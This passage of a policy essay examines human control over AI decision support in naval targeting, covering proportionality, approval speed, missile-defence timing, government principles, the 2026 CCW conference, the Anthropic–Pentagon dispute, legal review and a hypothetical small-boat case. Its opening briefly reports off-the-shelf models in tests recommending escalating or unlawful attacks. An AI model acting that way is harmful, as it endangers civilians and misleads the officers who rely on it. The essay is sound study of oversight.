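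These figures don't predict how often a current model, adapted for a navy and restricted to lawful targets, would recommend an unlawful attack, because the models tested were off-the-shelf versions that made the decisions themselves, with no officer to refuse. Two findings still matter for approval. Since the models differed so much, whoever chooses a model for a headquarters also chooses which errors its officers will have to catch. And if recommendations become more violent step by step, an officer may compare each one with the previous one instead of with the law.

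### What a number leaves out

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that numerical outputs narrow judgements of proportionality. Software can estimate only part of what makes civilian harm excessive. Suppose a navy is considering attacking an ammunition ship anchored off a fishing town, and a model predicts four civilian deaths. The model does not estimate the loss of fishing boats, the harm to families who depend on them, or the military advantage of destroying the ammunition.

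The commander could still consider all of that. But the screen shows only the number, and if headquarters has set a limit of five deaths, the easiest thing to do is check whether four is less than five. If the commander does only that, nobody has judged whether the harm is excessive. According to Kahn and colleagues, Dorsey and her colleague Marta Bo are among the scholars who warn in related work that badly introduced decision support can turn operators into passive recipients of its output.

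Numbers can also lead a commander to consider people who would otherwise have been overlooked. Dorsey's concern is therefore strongest where staff treat the estimate as a complete answer, and much weaker where it prompts them to ask what else the explosion would do. An approval of the kind Dorsey describes may meet the condition of time but not the condition of information, because the officer has considered only the harm that the software could count.

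### Approval at machine speed

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for a House hearing that day, including experts from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

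Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) had put this concern in legal terms in June, arguing that the speed and scale of AI-supported attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. A military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't cite the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for planned strikes, because the attacker chooses when they happen, but less so for a ship under attack, whose crew did not choose the deadline.

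A high rate of strikes doesn't by itself prove that people approved them without real review. If a proper review takes one officer 20 minutes, reviewing the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day of the war with Iran would take 333 hours. Forty-two officers could do that in one eight-hour shift. A large headquarters can find that many, and it may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. With only four officers on the same shift, each review would have to take less than two minutes. A legislature that wants to know whether approval was real should ask how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected.

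### Missile defence and decisions made in advance

The strongest case against insisting on human approval concerns a missile that is already on its way. Take an invented example. A ship detects a sea-skimming missile 28 kilometres away and wants to destroy it at least five kilometres from the hull. The missile flies at 300 metres per second and the ship's interceptor averages 900. The time available before launch is

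23,000 / 300 − 5,000 / 900 ≈ 71 seconds.

If the crew and its equipment need 15 seconds to establish a track and identify it, 56 seconds remain for a decision. With the same 15 seconds taken out, a supersonic missile flying at 900 metres per second would leave five seconds. Four such missiles arriving together would leave little more than a second for each. According to Army guidance for Patriot, operators also have very limited time to decide on ballistic missiles.

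Some maritime scholars consider meaningful human control unworkable for reasons like these. If the standard requires a person to examine every target, a captain who complies may lose the ship. A standard that lets an officer approve by pressing a button within five seconds protects nobody, because the officer has no time to find a reason to refuse and would approve by reflex.

People can make the decision before the ship enters dangerous waters, when the captain can set limits on when, where and against what the defence system may fire without further approval. For example, the captain might allow automatic fire only during a declared missile threat, only within 20 kilometres of the ship, and only at objects approaching it at an altitude below 100 metres and a speed above 250 metres per second. The captain would also suspend automatic fire while friendly aircraft were returning, and a watch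 officer could stop it at any time.

Flight 655 was about 4,100 metres up and flying at just under 200 metres per second, so these limits would have excluded it on both altitude and speed. They would also exclude a missile that dives from high altitude. Widening them to include such missiles would bring the limits closer to where airliners fly, and the captain has to make that trade-off before anyone knows what the enemy will fire.

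An advance decision can meet the five conditions better than a rushed approval. The captain has hours to make it and can study test results and air routes, ask experts ashore, or leave the automatic mode off. But the captain is judging a class of objects and knows nothing about the particular one. That is acceptable for an anti-ship missile, because it has nobody aboard, it is a lawful target whoever launched it, and its speed, height and course are nearly all anyone needs to know about it.

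The same method works badly for most other targets at sea. Speed and course cannot establish whether a small boat is carrying explosives or fishermen, or whether a tanker has become a military objective. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives a related warning against extending autonomous targeting from tightly constrained air defence to cities and other settings where conditions may differ from those in the AI systems' training.

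Limits also go out of date. A captain may set them at noon for an empty stretch of sea, and by dusk a helicopter evacuating an oil platform may be flying low towards the ship. The helicopter would be too slow to meet the minimum speed in this example, but a captain who had lowered that minimum to catch slow attack drones would have to change it before the helicopter came within range.

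## The principles governments have adopted

Governments' principles for military AI are far more general than the orders a captain gives a watch officer to limit automatic fire. Nearly all call for human responsibility, but they differ in whether they are binding, whether they cover AI decision support or only autonomous weapons, whom they hold responsible, and who checks compliance. Two texts can also use the same phrase but impose different duties.

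### The United States and NATO

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles for AI, which must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply in and out of combat, so they cover even a program that only ranks contacts. The first requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. The equitable principle calls for reducing unintended bias, the reliable principle for testing a system for defined uses, and the governable principle for being able to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

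The "traceable" principle is narrower than its name suggests because it concerns how a system was built. It requires staff to understand the technology and developers to use auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A navy could comply fully and still be unable to find out whether AI had helped choose a particular target. CENTCOM was unable to find this out after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

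The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons, which must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive is less strict than Defense One's description of US policy, in which a human must select every target. It permits autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, such as a destroyer's automatic missile defence, do not need that approval.

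The directive covers some decision support. It applies to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These include weapons whose software identifies contacts or draws the operator's attention to them, so the directive probably covers the threat-ranking function of a ship's combat system. It probably does not cover Maven, which is a planning tool rather than a weapon, although Maven can affect far more strikes in a day.

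In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They cover AI applications in general, and member governments have committed politically to following them. A NATO review board helps allies put them into practice, but it cannot discipline a navy that ignores them.

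All three texts call for "appropriate levels" of judgement, but they place the duty on different people. Suppose the frigate that sank the ferry had been subject to all of them. An officer who had time to check the ferry timetable but didn't would have fallen short of the US principle, which applies to personnel. If the display left no time or means to check, the designers may have breached the directive. NATO's text requires that "clear human responsibility shall apply" but does not specify whose, so the ally that owns the frigate would have to decide who was responsible.

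### What has changed in US policy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that set out to clarify what "Responsible AI" means at the Pentagon, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the strategy required officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Neither the heading nor that requirement repeals the five principles, but the clause stops suppliers from adding their own limits, and the heading gives staff little reason to expect the department to enforce its limits strictly.

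Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what an "autonomous weapon" is. Without the House bill on human judgement, the Pentagon can change the directive on its own, though Congress has required it to report any changes and, each year, its approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can use those reports to ask questions, but changes can take effect without their approval.

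Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A dedicated command could develop expertise in how autonomous weapons fail. It would also have an interest in fielding them, which is a reason to leave approval of new weapons to officials outside it.

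### Australia, India and China

Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 left the officer in The Cove's imagined scenario without a standard. A 2019 paper that Australia gave to a UN meeting has a more practical account of control over weapons. It describes a "system of control" that runs from a weapon's design through training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures to evaluation after its use. The paper describes well where people can influence a strike, but it doesn't settle what the last person able to do so must do when only ninety seconds are available.

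India's armed forces published a framework in October 2024 for evaluating whether AI is trustworthy. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Evaluators can look for all five in software, so the framework is useful for deciding whether to accept a classifier for a ship. None of the principles covers who is accountable if the ship later fires based on the classifier's output.

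China's 2021 position paper on military AI gives little detail on testing, but it calls for humans to be ultimately liable, for states to set up a mechanism for accountability, and for weapons to remain "under human control". That last phrase sounds much like the ICRC's "meaningful human control", but the resemblance is partly superficial. In 2022 China described the "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to count. A weapon with a working off switch would therefore not meet the description, even if its operator understood nothing about the targets it chose.

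### International texts

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers, endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. These principles rule out blaming the software, but they don't help divide responsibility between a captain who fired and an admiral who sent an untested system into a busy strait.

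The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is broader than the guiding principles because it covers decision support as well as weapons. It is also more specific about people, saying that states should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and should train those who use or approve AI to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. A navy that gave its watch officers no such training would clearly depart from the declaration. But the declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body inspects the training.

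The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar commitments, but support from the largest powers has declined. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the outcome in Seoul the next year. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

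UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, of December 2024, came closest to treating decision support as a separate subject. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Russia and North Korea voted against it. A later resolution, 80/58, provided for informal exchanges among governments and other groups in Geneva in June 2026, which can prepare new rules but cannot adopt them. Human Rights Watch urged governments to use the meeting to clarify how existing law applies to AI in targeting and to identify where new rules are needed.

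| Text | Does it bind? | Does it cover decision support? | Whom does it make answerable? | Who checks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US AI principles | As internal policy | Yes | Personnel who develop, deploy or use AI | The Pentagon |
| Directive 3000.09 | As internal policy | Only as part of a weapon system | Designers, approving officials, commanders and operators | Senior Pentagon officials, with reports to Congress |
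| NATO principles | Politically | Yes | People, without specifying whom | Each ally, with help from a NATO board |
| Australian policy | As internal policy | Yes, in general terms | Commanders, mainly under existing law | The defence department |
| Indian framework | As guidance | Yes | Nobody in its five principles | Developers and evaluators |
| Chinese position paper | No | Partly; most duties concern weapons | Humans, as ultimately liable | Each state |
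| 2019 guiding principles | No | No | A human chain of command | Each state |
| Political Declaration | Politically | Yes | States, senior officials and the chain of command | Each endorsing state |
| REAIM documents | Politically | Yes | States and the people who use AI | Each endorsing state |
| Resolution 79/239 | No | Yes | States, under existing law | Nobody; the secretary-general collects views |

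None of these texts gives an outside body the power to examine a strike. The texts that cover decision support most fully are the easiest to ignore. Directive 3000.09 has the most developed approval procedure, but it covers decision support only where the support is part of a weapon.

### The November 2026 review conference

At their Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the CCW's parties asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, according to the legal news service Jurist. The parties could have begun work on a binding treaty, but they will instead decide after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

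Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority supported their proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen states were ready to finish negotiating within a year. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It also raised procedural objections and had blocked the agenda on the first day.

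Because the CCW works by consensus, a single objection could block a proposal. The majority weakened its proposal in stages. By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term few people present seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning the draft provided for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

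Governments that negotiate usually commit to seeking an agreement, whereas experts can draft a text that no government has promised to adopt. Switzerland's ambassador, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. That is fair in that the experts now have an instrument to draft and a deadline. But any party can still stop the result from becoming binding, and Russia and the United States have shown they are willing to object.

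The campaign Stop Killer Robots reports in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states support a treaty, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting *or open to* negotiating one. The count may overstate support for a treaty, since a government that is open to talks may still reject the resulting text.

The experts' work mostly excludes decision support. It covers lethal autonomous weapons, which under the UN's definition act without human intervention, and an officer on a frigate who approves an attack recommended by software has intervened. Any resulting rules could still affect ships in two ways. A combat system may meet the definition whenever it is in automatic mode. Drafters could also specify what counts as human intervention, and if a click after five seconds of review did not qualify, some systems that navies now call decision support would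 fall under the new rules.

### New rules or existing law

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments did not design the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. When the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate, the ICRC said it regretted this and repeated its call for binding rules.

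In a separate argument about decision support, Human Rights Watch says that militaries are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, so commanders may lack the information they need to anticipate an attack's effects. It also argues that the general references to "responsibility" in the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents could obscure duties that states already have. It wants a moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until governments agree on better safeguards. It would then require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and to work at a speed and scale that their users can follow.

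The moratorium's effect at sea would depend heavily on what "basis" means. If a captain attacks a tanker because a model ranked it first, AI is clearly the basis for the decision. It is less clear how the moratorium would apply to a ship whose software classifies an incoming missile while the radar independently shows its speed and course. A moratorium that covered only planned strikes would slow a navy down, but extending it to missile defence could lead to the loss of a ship.

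Those who consider existing law sufficient point out that it applies whatever technology a military uses. A commander must distinguish a ferry from a missile boat whether the information comes from a lookout or a neural network. Russia also argues that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States, by contrast, accepts that guidance beyond existing law could be useful, but wants it to be voluntary. Voluntary norms are easier to revise as the technology changes, and a treaty written for today's systems might suit later ones poorly.

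The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Human Rights Watch's argument about self-imposed deadlines relies on the existing duty to take precautions. If that argument is right, a hurried attack on an unverified tanker may already be unlawful without a new treaty. But existing law doesn't set how many recommendations one officer may review in an hour, or require a navy to record which targets AI proposed. The case for binding rules is strongest on such questions, because governments that want common answers have to write them down.

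A binding agreement would still have to include the states that use the technology most. Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on military AI could commit the navies of states that joined and put pressure on the rest, but it would not bind them.

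### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where governments have set few binding limits, a supplier can try to set its own by contract, as Anthropic did when it supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon accepted these terms for a time, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

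That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of sensitive defence contracts, or might use an emergency production law to compel it to provide its services. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

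The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A military that depends on a supplier's product also has reason to worry if the supplier may object to how it is used. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

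Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that the restrictions concerned what Claude could do safely. The company considered the model too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and believed existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this account, Anthropic was declining to sell its product for two purposes, and the government remained free to pursue them with another company's product.

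The best evidence for the government's fear of a veto is Emil Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to a restriction. No commander facing a missile attack could wait for such a call, and someone outside the chain of command would decide the answer. But the offer would have loosened a prohibition that otherwise had no exceptions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

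The two sides' positions are partly compatible. A government decides how its forces fight, and a company can ordinarily decide what it will sell, unless a law compels it. It is harder to say what the government may do to a company that refuses. The government can buy from a competitor, which Anthropic didn't dispute. The lawsuits are about whether it could also designate the company a security risk.

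There are two main court cases because the Pentagon made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech, denied it a fair procedure, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The record showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

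On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That concern could remain valid despite the finding about deployed models, because a company that can't access the current version still trains the next one. The Pentagon's own testing before deployment partly addresses the concern, though a test may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances.

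At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

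Neither ruling decides whether the military may use AI in autonomous weapons. Even if Anthropic wins, its terms would do little to help an officer who has to approve a target, because they did not restrict decision support. Commanders could use Claude within Maven without breaching either restriction. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the restrictions and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model, so it depended on the Pentagon to report a breach.

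An "any lawful use" clause is weak for a different reason, which is that it permits whatever the law does not forbid, and no US statute forbids autonomous weapons as such. Under such a contract, the main specific limit on them is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Congress could make that limit more permanent by passing the House bill, and could then decide for itself whether the rules should also cover software that only recommends a target.

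## How a command can put the principles into practice

Governments' principles call for "appropriate" human judgement and leave each navy to work out what that means aboard a ship. A navy can do this by settling certain questions at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to buy it to any inquiry into harm it contributed to. For example, a destroyer may use a classifier to label small boats. A captain who has minutes to respond to a label can't find out how the classifier performs in haze or whether a lawyer has approved this use of it, so other people have to answer those questions before the ship sails.

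### Legal review before the system reaches a ship

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. Some of the states that drafted the Protocol wanted an international body to do this, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that the Protocol has more than 170 parties but cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States isn't a party but reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

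The article doesn't mention decision support. Buchan defines a "means of warfare" as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. By this definition, a ship's navigation software doesn't need review, but software that processes information for targeting does, even if people make the final decision. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* takes a similar view and recommends reviewing all AI decision support for the use of force, at least as good practice. Blanchard and Bruun consider the matter unsettled because states have not examined it systematically.

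American practice is narrower and covers only weapons and weapon systems. The destroyer's classifier would probably still need a review if it feeds the ship's fire control, because Buchan counts software as part of a weapon system when it is integral to the attack. A planning tool ashore might not need one. Buchan's broader reading makes more sense, because a false label can lead to the same attack wherever the software runs.

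Reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds the state. For a ship, that includes the law on neutral merchant vessels, regardless of the dispute over which of the Protocol's targeting rules apply at sea. Reviewers may approve a system on conditions, such as defensive use only, use only in predictable surroundings, or direct human control throughout. States usually keep reviews secret, so the captain won't know about these conditions unless somebody copies them into the ship's orders.

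Lawyers disagree about how often to repeat the review. Buchan requires a new one after a material change to the system or to the state's obligations under international law, but not continuous review, while Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, warn of "intention creep", as when operators turned Project Maven from a video-analysis tool into one for targeting. A navy can avoid much of this argument by listing in advance the changes that require a new review. The list would include new training data, a new type of label, a new connection to a weapon or a new treaty obligation, but not a faster processor. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests borrowing assessment methods from reviews of cyber weapons.

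Assaad and Dorsey think that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems could in principle have passed even a thorough review, and that the main problem was how the military used them to produce targets at great speed. A navy therefore needs to control how it uses a system as well as approve the system itself.

### Testing in local waters and traffic

The ICRC recommends testing decision support amid realistic civilian activity and enemy deception, and observing how users respond to it. Tests for a strait should include local fishing boats, smugglers and ferries, in the haze and darkness the crew will meet. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to build a dataset that captures every aspect of such a place. Testers should therefore tell commanders which conditions they left out.

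They also need enough boats. Suppose a navy wants to be confident that the classifier labels fewer than 1% of fishing boats hostile. If the true error rate is exactly 1% and errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors among 100 boats is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so a perfect score on 100 boats proves little. With 300 boats the chance falls to about 5%. The navy thus needs roughly 300 different boats without a single error, and 300 pictures of the same ten boats on a calm morning would be much weaker evidence.

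Attacks are rarer than ordinary fishing traffic, so testers have to use their own sailors as attackers. The results depend on how well those sailors imitate an enemy who may change tactics after the first week of a war. The ICRC therefore wants developers to retest a system when its intended use changes or when it performs worse in combat than expected. It also wants users to know if the system has been tested only in simulation.

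### Limits, training and records

Test results become useful to a captain when staff turn them into orders. Blanchard and Bruun use the term "control architecture" for the arrangements that determine who may authorise a system's use, under what conditions and with how much automation. An invented order for the destroyer's classifier might contain these limits:

- The crew may use it in the strait by day, in the weather covered by the tests.
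- A "hostile" label is enough reason to alert the captain, point a camera at the boat and call it by radio.
- Nobody may fire on the strength of the label alone.
- If the data behind a label is more than two minutes old, the display must change the label to "unknown".

The second and third limits matter most because they let the crew act immediately on a doubtful label, but only in ways that do no harm if the label is wrong.

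Babick, a retired US naval officer, argues in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that watch teams should learn to question the software by asking which data produced a recommendation, how confident the model is and what it left out. Babick also wants crews to be able to work without the software, noting that sailors' skill at navigating by the stars declined within a generation of GPS. CIMSEC's *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center* likewise recommends that watchstanders use AI while remembering that it can be biased or misread a situation. A crew can practise working without the classifier by switching it off in some drills, and practise questioning it in others where an instructor makes it give wrong labels.

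Equipment should automatically save the labels, the sensor data and the crew's conversations, all timestamped by one clock, because nobody has time to write a log during an attack. The false altitude reports on the Vincennes went unexplained because there was no such recording.

If the classifier contributes to harm, the captain should preserve these records and stop relying on it for that type of contact until someone finds the cause. The fleet should warn every ship that has the same version. An officer from outside the captain's chain of command should lead the inquiry, since the people who bought the system or sent it to the strait may share the blame. That officer can then work backwards, asking whether the crew followed the order, whether the order reflected the tests, whether the tests included boats like this one, and whether the legal review covered this use. The command should use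 the answers to develop new tests and orders, whether or not anyone is punished.

### Three proposed frameworks

Assaad and Dorsey, an engineer and a lawyer, published their framework with Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They divide a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment, and attach legal duties to each. Planners identify the relevant law, designers make the system explainable and auditable, developers test it, and the armed forces train its users. Commanders keep the power to question or override the system's output throughout the targeting cycle. The framework is strong on purchasing because it would make suppliers demonstrate compliance before a state buys a system. Assaad and Dorsey are less convincing when they call models whose reasoning nobody can examine "ill-suited for military decision-making". Taken literally, this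 would exclude most modern image classifiers, including some with well-tested limits.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture of November 2026 tries to build legal limits into the software itself. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, designed it for AI agents that act without someone approving each step. It would work roughly as follows in a military mission:

1. The armed forces register the system and name the officer accountable for it.
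2. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a computer can apply, such as the area, period and types of target allowed.
3. An officer approves the plan, and the system records that officer as the person who set its limits.
4. Before each action, separate software checks the rules and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.
5. If the system loses contact, it continues under the rules it carries, and its authority ends at limits set beforehand.

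For some kinds of attack, the plan can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer. Australian defence policy already requires an identifiable accountable officer for each function that uses AI. The worked example is a fictional mission by a search-and-rescue drone. Blycha and colleagues are still running simulations to test whether the architecture reduces harm.

A navy could adapt the idea to decision support. The separate software could withhold labels outside the tested area, or block a firing command that lacks a second officer's approval. The navy couldn't write a reliable rule for whether a particular fisherman is hostile. Blycha and colleagues leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and accept that the system would still need an Article 36 review.

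Babick writes from the point of view of a destroyer's executive officer, the second in command. He wants AI that runs entirely on the ship's own hardware, shows its reasoning and sources, and fails "loudly enough" for the watch to notice. He also wants the crew to have a manual way to do every task the AI does. Most of his examples concern maintenance, logs and emergency procedures, but his demands apply at least as strongly to a system that labels contacts. Babick works for the defence technology company EdgeRunner and has a background in AI that runs on local devices, so he has a stake in the demand for onboard hardware. That demand is still sensible for a ship that may lose its satellite link.

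| Framework | What it mainly requires | Who is answerable | Tried in service? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assaad and Dorsey | Legal and technical checks from planning to use, with repeated reviews | States and commanders | No trial reported |
| Blycha and colleagues | Registration, limits enforced by software, automatic records | The named officer and the state's armed forces | No trial reported; simulations under way |
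| Babick | Operation without a network, visible reasons, manual fallback | The commanding officer | No trial reported |

Some of the practices are much older than these proposals. Several states carry out legal reviews, and Aegis crews already enter limits on automatic fire in advance. But nobody has shown that any of the three packages improves decisions at sea. Babick's would be the easiest to try, because a captain could switch off the network during an exercise and watch what the crew does.

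### A small boat in a strait

In a hypothetical case, a destroyer is escorting three merchant ships through a strait by day. Its country is at peace with the coastal states, but armed groups have attacked ships there with boats full of explosives. The rules of engagement allow the captain to defend the destroyer and the merchant ships. A small boat six nautical miles away is approaching at 30 knots, and the classifier labels it hostile.

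At 30 knots, the boat covers half a mile a minute. Assuming the destroyer is stationary, the boat closes from six miles to two in (6 − 2) / 0.5 = 8 minutes and reaches the ship in 6 / 0.5 = 12 minutes. The captain has chosen two miles as the distance at which to decide whether to fire, but crossing that line doesn't make the boat a lawful target.

| Time and distance | System shows | Independent check | Warning | Who decides, and on what ground | Recorded |
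| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 min, 6 miles | "Hostile, 86%", from speed, course and lack of AIS | Radar operator confirms speed and course | Radio call in English | Tactical action officer (TAO) alerts the captain and crew; no force involved | Label, score, data used, software version |
| 2 min, 5 miles | "Hostile, 88%" | Lookouts and camera; a merchant crew describes the boat | Radio call in the local language | Captain takes charge; no force involved | Video, calls and any replies |
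| 4 min, 4 miles | "Hostile, 91%" | Helicopter crew looks for weapons and fishing gear | Siren, lights and flares | Captain has a gun made ready; no force involved | Helicopter's report and who heard it |
| 6 min, 3 miles | "Hostile, 93%" | Helicopter crew watches how the people aboard react | Shots into the water well ahead of the boat | Captain, under the rules of engagement | Time and direction of shots, boat's response |
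| 8 min, 2 miles | "Hostile, 95%" | Captain compares all reports, including those that suggest an innocent boat | Final radio call | Captain alone; may fire only in self-defence or to defend the merchant ships | Decision, reasons and contrary evidence |

The score rises from 86% to 95% only because the boat gets closer. An officer who reads the increase as new evidence of hostile intent counts the approach twice. The captain learns much more from the helicopter and lookout reports, since the classifier didn't produce them.

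Suppose the helicopter crew sees drums wired together in the bow and two men who look at the flares, duck at the warning shots and keep coming. The captain then has good grounds to believe an attack is imminent and that warnings won't stop it. The captain may lawfully fire, but with no more force than is needed to stop the boat. If the crew instead sees nets and six people waving, the captain has no such grounds, even with a 95% score.

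The hardest version is a boat carrying two people and a tarpaulin, but the captain may have time to learn more. Suppose the destroyer's gun needs a minute to stop the boat, and an explosion would be dangerous within a quarter of a mile. The boat travels half a mile in that minute, so the captain must fire by the time it is three-quarters of a mile away, at ten and a half minutes. Waiting until then would give the helicopter two and a half more minutes to look under the tarpaulin or disable the engine.

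If the local groups also have rockets with a range of three miles, waiting is far more dangerous, and intelligence about their weapons matters more than the classifier's score. A captain could also gain time by steaming directly away at 20 knots. This would cut the closing speed to 10 knots, so the boat would need 24 minutes instead of eight to come within two miles (ignoring the time to turn and accelerate). But the destroyer would leave the merchant ships behind.

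The boat may also turn towards one of the merchant ships under escort. A captain's right to defend the destroyer doesn't automatically extend to a merchant ship under another country's flag, and states differ on when it does. The government therefore has to settle the legal basis for protecting those ships before the escort begins, as it has in this case.

### The same boat without the data link

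Now suppose the destroyer lost its data link ten minutes before the boat appeared. It no longer receives contacts from other ships, video from its helicopter or messages from headquarters. Its own radar, camera and short-range voice radio still work. The classifier runs on the ship, as Babick recommends, but some of the data it normally uses is out of date.

| Time and distance | System shows | Check that replaces the link | Warning | Who decides, and on what ground | Recorded |
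| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 min, 6 miles | "Link lost", and "unknown" instead of "hostile" | Own radar gives speed and course | Radio call in English | TAO alerts the captain and crew; no force involved | Time of link loss and age of all shared data, stored aboard |
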